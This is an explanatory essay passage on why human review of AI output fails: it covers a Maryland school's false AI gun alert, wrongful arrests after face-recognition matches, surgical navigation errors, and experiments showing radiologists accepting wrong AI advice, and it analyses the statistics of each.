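Human review can fail even when the reviewers have plenty of time and the error is in plain text. Google's 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, a family of multimodal medical models, included an AI-written report on a brain scan that mentioned old damage in the "left basilar ganglia". No such structure exists. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain, and the basilar artery is a blood vessel at its base. The many people who wrote the paper didn't notice the error before publishing it. Google later said the model had learned a common mistranscription of "basal". If so, the finding may have been correct, but a doctor reading the report couldn't have been sure which part of the brain it meant.

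A trained person using Sonio Detect can compare the label with the image on the same screen. A surgeon using TruDi often can't make a similar check, because the screen shows the instrument's position as an icon on a scan taken before the operation, and the icon looks just as precise when it is 5 mm off. Surgeons most need navigation where the instrument is hardest to see, which is also where a wrong position is hardest to detect. They also can't pause to review the position, since they move the instrument while watching the display.

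Surgeons usually check the system by touching a landmark visible through the endoscope, such as a ridge of bone, and seeing whether the icon is in the right place. This can reveal a miscalibrated instrument or a misaligned scan. It won't detect a tracker that slips afterwards, and it doesn't test whether TruSeg has labelled an artery correctly. The surgeon could check those labels before the operation, and the 2023 version of TruDi added a way to edit them manually.

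The companies and the FDA rely on the surgeon to notice errors. According to the record of the November 2021 recall, the carotid artery could be damaged "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error". Surgeons do detect some errors. In the study of all sinus navigation systems, the odds that the surgeon abandoned navigation were 1.5 times as high when the reported problem was imprecision as when it was another device fault. But the odds of a spinal fluid leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision, which suggests that surgeons sometimes noticed too late. This figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 74) because there were only 14 leaks. It may also be too high, since a leak gives the surgical team a reason to look for a navigation error they might otherwise have missed.

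## A false gun alert at a Maryland school, and arrests after wrong face matches

On the evening of October 20, 2025, reviewers checked a gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. This was easier than checking where TruDi places an instrument, which a surgeon often has no quick way to do. The reviewers looked at the picture and correctly decided within two minutes that it didn't show a gun. Armed police still came and handcuffed four teenagers.

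### From alert to handcuffs

The alert came from Gun Detect, a narrow imaging AI made by the Virginia company Omnilert. It searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. The school district introduced it in 2023 and had it running in every school by spring 2024.

Taki Allen, then 16, was sitting outside the school with three friends after football practice, waiting for a ride and eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times:

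| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

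The students later sued, and in their complaint they say the police arrived slightly earlier, at 7:21, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026). Either way, the police arrived at least 15 minutes after the cancellation.

Simpson (2026) summarises the students' account of what followed in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. After the officers found no weapon, one thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

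### Who reviewed the alert

When Omnilert's software rates a threat as likely enough, the company's monitoring staff review the alert before the school receives it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). They reviewed this image and forwarded it, which was a mistake, but possibly a reasonable one. A monitor who can't rule out a gun should probably forward the image, since people can die if a gun is missed, and a false alert should take the next reviewer only a minute or two to check.

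The next reviewers were the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a facilitator from the police department. Under the district's protocol, trained safety staff either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. The reviewers cancelled this alert, so this step of the protocol worked as intended.

Other people, including the principal, also received the alert, but only "for awareness purposes", in the district's words. The principal was not supposed to decide how to respond. State investigators counted 15 recipients, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner.

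The school resource officer and the precinct could also have asked whether the alert was still active. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer passed the report to the precinct, and officers set off for the school. Those officers had not seen the cancellation, although ten people in their department had received the original notification.

### How the cancellation was lost

In a November 2025 report, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog for schools, attributed part of the failure to the principal viewing the alert on her phone. The alert came as a text message with a link to a video, which she opened, paused and enlarged. The cancellation came as another text message, which someone zooming in on the student's hand could easily miss.

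The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police who had already cleared the grounds. The students allege that she did nothing to find out whether the alert was still active. That allegation is too strong if she tried to reach the safety staff before calling the resource officer, but The Baltimore Banner's account doesn't make clear which she did first.

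The Inspector General recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. This might have helped the principal, but it would not have helped anyone who got the report after her, because she sent the resource officer a screenshot, which doesn't update when somebody cancels the alert. By the time officers were on their way, the report described a suspicious person with a weapon. It left out that software had raised the alarm, that the gun was only a possibility and that three people had already ruled it out. The Inspector General also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

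The number of recipients matters as well, and the Inspector General asked the district to review it. If any recipient can set off a police response, the expected number of needless responses is roughly:

needless responses = false alerts × recipients per alert × chance that a recipient wrongly calls the police

The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023. With 2,000 false alerts sent to 15 people each, recipients have 30,000 chances to make a mistake. Even if they act wrongly only once in 30,000 times, the district should expect one needless armed response. Reducing the list to five people would cut that risk by two thirds.

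There is a case for a longer list, because the central reviewers could one day cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who knows the building might notice the mistake. *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that no one be able to override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. That would have stopped the response at Kenwood, but it would also delay a principal who was right. Another of the group's proposals, with less of a downside, would have dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and require dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. The group also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, so that they arrive knowing the evidence may be weak.

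The district chose more training as its first remedy. It said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025 and reminded resource officers of the procedure for calls after school hours. The Inspector General recommended training twice a year for senior staff and police, partly because the earlier training was hard to verify. Investigators heard that administrators had attended sessions in person before the system went live, but the district had no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. Training would make a principal more likely to call the safety office first, but it is a weaker safeguard than a dispatch check because it relies on people remembering a rule while they believe a student may be armed.

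### What the 96%, 1% and 90% figures mean

The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures apply to the same period, the monitoring forwarded 40 of every 1,000 initial detections, and fewer than one of those 40 required notifying the police.

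The students' lawyers cite the second figure as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, the figure doesn't establish this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A camera system that flags a realistic toy pistol, or the real one on a school officer's belt, has done what it reasonably can, even though nobody needs to call the police. The Inspector General's figure is a count of decisions about whether there was a threat, not of objects the software misidentified. Calculating the rate of misidentification would require a record of what each flagged object turned out to be.

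The 1% figure is still more useful to the people who receive the alerts. A principal needs to know how often these alerts warrant a police response, and fewer than one in a hundred do.

That is hard to square with the number that allegedly came with the Kenwood alert. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. A detector's score usually reflects the images that its developers used to train and test it, and guns are far more common in those than in a schoolyard. Suppose that half the images in a test collection contain a gun, and that nine out of ten images with a score of 90% do. In that collection, the score is well calibrated, and it means that an image with this score is nine times as likely to come from the gun half as from the other half. The odds at a school depend on how common guns are there:

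odds that the object is a gun = odds before the alert × 9

If one in 10,000 objects in students' hands is a gun, the odds that the alert is right are 9 to 9,999, or about 1 in 1,100. A score that was right 90% of the time in the laboratory would then be right about 0.09% of the time. These figures are invented, and Omnilert may adjust its scores for rare events. But positive predictive value depends on how rare guns are, just as a medical test's depends on how rare the disease is. The district's record is also a reason not to take the 90% literally, because if most of its alerts had scores in that range and the scores were accurate, most would have involved a gun.

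A better-calibrated score might have made no difference at Kenwood, where the trained reviewers cancelled the alert despite the 90% score. It is unknown whether the score influenced the principal. The next section covers experiments on how people respond to wrong advice from an AI.

The investigators also disputed that the software had mistaken a chip bag for a gun. They concluded that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held an object that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the bag. Both explanations could be true, since a shiny object held like a pistol could look like one, and in both the software detected a gun that wasn't there.

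### The disagreement about bias

Allen and his friends are Black, and the Inspector General had received complaints that the software flagged students of colour more often than others. The investigation found no bias. According to the Baltimore Banner, the reasoning was that the software doesn't consider a person's race or gender and looks only at a moving object.

This describes the software's design and doesn't rule out a difference in results. A detector that never receives a person's race could still produce more false alerts for some groups, for example if it learned from its training images to distinguish dark objects from light skin better than from dark skin. Comparing false alerts per hour of footage of Black and white students would test for that. No such difference is known in Omnilert's software, and a single incident isn't enough to show one.

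Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding. He believes the system would flag a Black person walking a dog on school property but not a white woman doing the same. He also asks whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white. Evidence about how the software works can't settle that second question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

### The lawsuit and a missed gun in Nashville

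On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials in Baltimore County Circuit Court (*Allen et al. v. Omnilert et al.*). They allege unreasonable searches and seizures, false imprisonment and negligence, and ask for compensatory and punitive damages. They also want a court order barring the county from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

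*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the students accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That goes too far, because the district had a protocol and its safety office followed it. The evidence better supports a narrower charge, which the Lawyers' Committee also makes, that nothing in the protocol stopped a cancelled alert from reaching the police by another route.

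Omnilert has declined to comment on the lawsuit. It said earlier that the system had worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. The district said that the Inspector General's report confirmed its account, and accepted the recommendations. County councilman Julian Jones, who had asked for a review, said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert's information helped prevent bad outcomes.

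The company's defence is accurate but incomplete, because the human review it refers to began with its own monitoring staff, who let the image through. It is unclear how much that matters legally. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, describes the case as a test of the promises these companies make about safer schools. Omnilert can argue that the cancellation broke the causal link between its error and the armed response, but the students can answer that Omnilert's notifications made the cancellation easy to miss.

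Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged failure to detect a real gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that Antonyous Henin, who survived the shooting with a graze wound, is suing Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed the system. Henin alleges that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the first shot, and that Omnilert hadn't properly disclosed how far detection depends on lighting, distance, camera placement and whether the weapon is visible. No court has ruled on these claims.

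SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* suggests the disclosure claim could have the widest consequences, because Omnilert could be liable for hiding known limits even if its software worked as designed. A school that believes the cameras will catch a gun may spend less on other precautions.

No human reviewer could have corrected the Antioch error, because the software produced no alert to review. Lowering the software's threshold would catch some guns it now misses, but it would also cause more false alerts like the one at Kenwood. The software would still not detect a gun in a pocket or out of a camera's view.

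### Arrests after wrong face matches

Police who use face recognition software often have a written rule requiring human review. The software converts a face from a security video into a list of numbers, compares it with the faces in a database and returns the most similar ones. It can return a lookalike even when the culprit isn't in the database, and large databases contain many lookalikes. If an innocent person's photograph has a one in a million chance of passing as a match, a search of 10 million photographs will produce about ten false matches. Police departments therefore commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead they must confirm with other evidence.

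Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The New York Times reported that June that a search of security footage had matched an old driving licence photograph of him. The document investigators received stated in capital letters that the match was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for arrest. They then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody. During questioning, Williams held the picture of the thief beside his own face, and the detectives could see that they were different men.

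New York police made a similar mistake in April 2025, as The New York Times reported that August. They were looking for a delivery worker who had exposed himself to a woman, and a face search returned several possible matches, including Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert). The department's rules also treated a match as only a lead. Detectives showed the woman a line-up that included Trevis Williams, and she picked him. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

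Neither line-up was an independent check on the face match. The software selects people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who compares faces is likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect who is there for some unrelated reason 15% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.80 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.3, which raises an even chance of guilt to 84%. If the suspect is there because a search of millions of faces found a close likeness, the witness might pick that person 60% of the time even if the suspect is innocent. Being picked then multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, which raises an even chance of guilt to 57%.

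Detroit changed its rules in a settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. A similar rule in New York would have required the detectives to find other evidence before arresting Trevis Williams ten months later.

The Forum, a local newspaper, reported in March 2026 that Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, was arrested in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than a thousand miles away, and spent more than five months in jail. Face recognition software had suggested her name, and a detective judged that her photographs resembled the woman on the bank's video. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time.

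A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. Many matches are correct, so this finding doesn't show that most such arrests are wrong. The error rate can't be calculated from the known mistakes, because nobody knows how many searches police ran, or how many wrongly matched people accepted a plea deal or had their charges dropped without publicity.

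Adding another reviewer at Kenwood would have achieved little, because three people had already concluded that there was no gun, but the officers were never told. In the face recognition cases, nobody had caught the error, and the police would have had to look for evidence that didn't depend on the face. Such evidence existed each time. Trevis Williams had his phone records, Lipps had her bank records, and Robert Williams had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft.

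## Experiments that give radiologists wrong AI advice

The reviewers at Kenwood High School overruled the software, while the detectives who received wrong face matches trusted the results. Incidents like these can't show how often people accept wrong AI advice, because nobody counts the times someone rejects it. Researchers can measure the rate in experiments where they decide beforehand which advice will be wrong. Many of these experiments use radiologists, whose answers are easy to compare with an agreed reading of the same scan.

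### Planted errors on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what looked like an AI system, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that usually runs from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5 (very probably cancer) and guides the next step, such as routine screening, an early recheck or a biopsy. A heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, appeared to mark the areas each suggestion was based on. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

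The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

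On average, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which leads to needless tests.

The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. A simple way to estimate a success rate from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which here gives 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. The system was right on only 70% of the next 40 mammograms. A system with that accuracy would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so the radiologists had good reason to think theirs was better. Some of what Dratsch and colleagues measured was therefore reasonable trust in a misleading record. The same could happen in a hospital if software does well during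 a trial period and then gets worse when the hospital changes its scanners.

The design also can't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because it compares mammograms that had right advice with mammograms that had wrong advice and gives no figure for the radiologists working alone. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly without help, right advice added about 20 percentage points and wrong advice took away about 40. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

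The effect may not be specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases.

### Extra marks and missing marks

Unlike the mammogram experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) includes readings made without AI. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once unaided and once with a commercial program that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On ten of the scans the program had mistakenly marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, so the researchers didn't need to plant errors.

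The program affected the three trainees most. They were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of these harmless structures without the program and in 7 with it, and their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from 9 to 21. Among three board-certified radiologists, the number of certain readings fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance. Three specialists in brain imaging were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

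The program also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with its marks. Average reading time for the whole group fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital might well accept some unnecessary MRI scans for these benefits, since a burst aneurysm can kill.

The study had only three readers at each level, so the differences between levels are uncertain. Kim and colleagues had also encouraged trust by showing everyone five correct examples first, and had told them to look at the marks before the plain scan. Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they doubted, for fear of legal trouble. That might explain some of the extra MRI recommendations, but not why the trainees also became less certain about what they saw.

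A missing AI prompt may be more dangerous than an extra one, because the reader has no cue for where to look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its cases contained far more AI errors than usual, but the size of the fall suggests that readers assumed areas without prompts were clear.

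### Changing one's mind

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people abandon an answer they have already given. The participants were 94 radiographers (the staff who take X-rays), 54 of them students. Each participant said whether X-rays of an arm or hand showed an abnormality, then saw the AI's heatmap, and finally saw its yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. On one examination that showed an abnormality, it reported none with 99.3% confidence.

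Students changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, and qualified radiographers did so after 19.3%. When the AI was right, its feedback raised the participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

These losses are far smaller than the gap in the mammogram study. The participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Their average trust in the AI also fell by 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5, which suggests they noticed it was poor. But the study is weak evidence because participants working alone were right only 52% of the time on a yes-or-no question, many of them looked at the X-rays on a phone, and each saw just three examinations.

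Wrong advice can also change a decision based on a written description instead of an image. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had drafted the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each description came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that was either sensible or badly wrong.

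Residents in the first three years of training chose the right next step 77.3% of the time when given a sensible estimate and 45.3% when given a wrong one. In the cancer cases, the number they got right fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. More advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. They also recognised the wrong estimates: their median confidence in them was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

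Surprisingly, the residents resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in Cologne, probably because the task was different. The residents were given a written description of what the image shows, so anyone who knows the rules can see that a 10% risk doesn't fit. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has less to check the advice against. The residents also hadn't seen a run of ten correct suggestions that would build their trust in the AI.

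### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A multimodal model can explain its answer, which gives a reader more to dispute than a number or a mark does. In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested how ten readers responded to such explanations. The 100 chest cases came from a teaching collection and included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers first diagnosed the cases unaided, then chose again from a list of options with help from one of two models, assigned at random.

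GPT-5 received patient details and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the same details with the images themselves, and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the descriptions, but the models were also different, so it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the descriptions. This weakens the earlier argument that the models' main problem is perception.

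In one published example, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model diagnosed synovial sarcoma, a cancer, but she had a solitary fibrous tumour. The model's rationale described in detail a well-defined, brightly enhancing nodule between the ribs, and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. Three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five ended with the correct diagnosis.

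Across the study, better rationales made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 1.71. Greater expertise made them less likely to, with an odds ratio of 0.54. An odds ratio multiplies odds and not percentages, so these figures take some converting:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p), and p = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions. The odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying by 1.71 gives 1.14, and 1.14 ÷ 2.14 is 53%. An odds ratio of 1.71 therefore doesn't mean that readers accept 71% more wrong suggestions. How much it changes the percentage depends on the starting point, as these invented starting rates show:

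| Starting acceptance rate | With a better rationale (× 1.71) | With a more expert reader (× 0.54) | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 40% | 53% | 26% | 38% |
| 80% | 87% | 68% | 79% |

The last column assumes that the two effects don't interact. If 1.71 applies to each extra point on the five-point quality scale, as is usual for such a result, a rationale rated two points higher would raise 40% to 66%, and expertise would no longer offset the increase.

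Better rationales also made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79). If readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions, they would now reject 16.5%. The overall effect for a hospital depends on how often the model is right. Suppose readers would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions. Over 100 cases with the model that is right 76% of the time, better rationales would lead them to accept about 2.7 more correct suggestions and 3.2 more wrong ones. With the model that is right 27% of the time, they would accept about one more correct suggestion and nearly ten more wrong ones. Some of the readers who accepted wrong suggestions would have been wrong anyway, but on these assumptions better rationales add more correct acceptances than wrong ones only when the model is right more than about 79% of the time.

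The odds ratio for rationales could overstate the effect of the writing, because Song's team scored the rationales that the models happened to produce. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for well, and readers are also more likely to choose it on their own. The sarcoma case may be an example, since a solitary fibrous tumour can also be well defined and enhance brightly. A reader who checked the description against the scan might have found nothing wrong.

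Readers handled suggestions better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82), presumably because it was more often right. The model's confidence had a weaker effect on expert readers, who had more knowledge of their own.

### Do explanations and heatmaps protect readers?

To separate the effect of an explanation from the difficulty of the case, researchers have to decide at random who sees one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital clinicians, most of whom would read chest X-rays as part of wider care rather than as specialists. The clinicians assessed patients with sudden breathing failure, using their symptoms, laboratory results and X-rays. They saw predictions from both an ordinary AI model and one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw image-based explanations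 of the predictions.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy from the biased model by 2.3 percentage points (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2), a result compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm. Sarah Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that much work remains to develop better explanation tools.

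Other tests of heatmaps are no more promising. In a study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the AI raised their accuracy to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, a heatmap shown before the AI's diagnosis lowered accuracy on X-rays with an abnormality from about 66% to 58%. A heatmap shows where the software found something relevant but not what it found, and the reader may reasonably conclude that an area without colour is normal.

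Written explanations are more persuasive, which can help or mislead readers. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw its advice alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. Written explanations alone made them rely on the AI too much. Adding the heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the four, perhaps because the heatmap showed readers where to check the text's claims.

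Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was medically correct, regardless of whether the AI's conclusion was. When the AI was wrong, a poor explanation helped participants notice the error, while a medically correct one made them more likely to agree. When the AI was right, a poor explanation made them less likely to agree. The safest explanations would therefore be worse whenever the AI's conclusion is wrong, but developers can't guarantee that.

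The best evidence that written explanations help comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases and randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

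Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their explanation that radiologists gained from step-by-step reasoning because they could spot flaws in it. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. With a bare diagnosis, they followed it 25% of the time if the short text around it was correct and 30.6% if it was not. The reasoning hardly improved their resistance to wrong advice, if at all. The gain may instead reflect GPT-4's accuracy, which was higher when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. However, a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning itself may have helped.

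Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, which made this the format to avoid. A list of five looks complete, which may discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

### Recording one's own reading first

Radiologists who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. RT Medical recommends this based on Song's study, in which readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80). But that finding is about confidence, not about writing down a diagnosis. All of Song's readers had made an unaided diagnosis in an earlier session, and four of five still chose the sarcoma.

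In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated 223 breasts without help. Four weeks later, they saw their ratings alongside a commercial AI's output and changed only 9.7% of the 2,230 ratings. The changes were mostly useful. Among the breasts that experts rated suspicious, the share that residents also rated suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

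That 9.7% doesn't prove that answering first protects people from bad advice, because the study had no group that saw the AI's output first, and much of that output may have agreed with the residents. Rainey and colleagues also collected an answer first and still found some harm from wrong advice. None of these experiments directly compared answering before seeing the AI's output with answering after.

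Forming a view before seeing the advice may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when shown before they had formed a view, but helped little when shown afterwards. Someone who has committed to an answer may reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. The trainees who missed almost a third of the aneurysms when working without the program would have given up a lot of accuracy by ignoring it.

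### Telling readers how often the AI is wrong

Radiologists often have to guess how reliable their software is. Many in the aneurysm study assumed that a commercial program must be good at finding aneurysms, and worried little about any it might miss. Experience with the tool may not correct such guesses. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system, used in hundreds of American hospitals, that missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

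The mammogram study shows why the figure would be worth having. Suppose a reader and an AI disagree, and exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, then:

odds that the AI is right = a × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − a))

Here a is the AI's accuracy and r is the reader's. If a reader is right 80% of the time and believes, after ten good suggestions, that the AI is right 92% of the time, they should think the AI has nearly a three in four chance of being right when the two disagree. It is then sensible to defer to the AI. But the AI's real accuracy is 70%, so its chance of being right in a disagreement is only 37%, and the reader should keep their own answer.

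None of these experiments tested this argument by comparing readers who knew the error rate with readers who didn't. A single error rate would also hide differences between easy and hard scans. RSNA reports a related proposal from Dratsch to show a probability for each output. That could help if the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, but the radiographers who saw a 99.3% probability on a wrong diagnosis would have been better off without it.

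### Training

More experienced clinicians accepted wrong advice less often in almost every study here. In the breast simulation, the odds of an advanced resident accepting a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of a junior resident. Such comparisons can't show whether experience itself made the difference or whether the groups differed in other ways. Any protection from experience takes years to acquire, and the least experienced readers often have the most to gain from AI.

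Short courses about AI are quicker, but there is little evidence for them. According to *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, a ten-minute tutorial improved the diagnoses residents made from brain MRI scans with a language model. They learned to give the model clearer instructions, but the study didn't test whether they could reject a wrong answer. Sánchez describes a trial that did test this, in 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect them from wrong advice.

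### Would rarer errors make reviewers more careful?

Sánchez objects that Dratsch and colleagues had their system give wrong advice on 12 of 40 mammograms, a far higher error rate than that of tools in clinical use. The objection is sound if the aim is to predict how many patients wrong advice would harm, because an AI that errs a tenth as often gives its users a tenth as many chances to be misled.

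Most alarms for a rare disease are false, so the rates of wrong advice in these experiments may not be high when only alarms are counted. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes three AI-supported programmes in which only 18% to 34% of the women called back for tests had cancer, even though radiologists had already reviewed the images. Half of the scans in the aneurysm study carried a false mark, which may be lower than the share of alarms that are false on a normal day.

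People who see many false alarms can also start to dismiss true ones. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read the mammograms first and radiologists read them second. The radiologists rejected 13 true cancers that the AI had flagged. In seven of those cases they knew the first reader was an AI, and in six they didn't, so distrust of machines doesn't explain the rejections.

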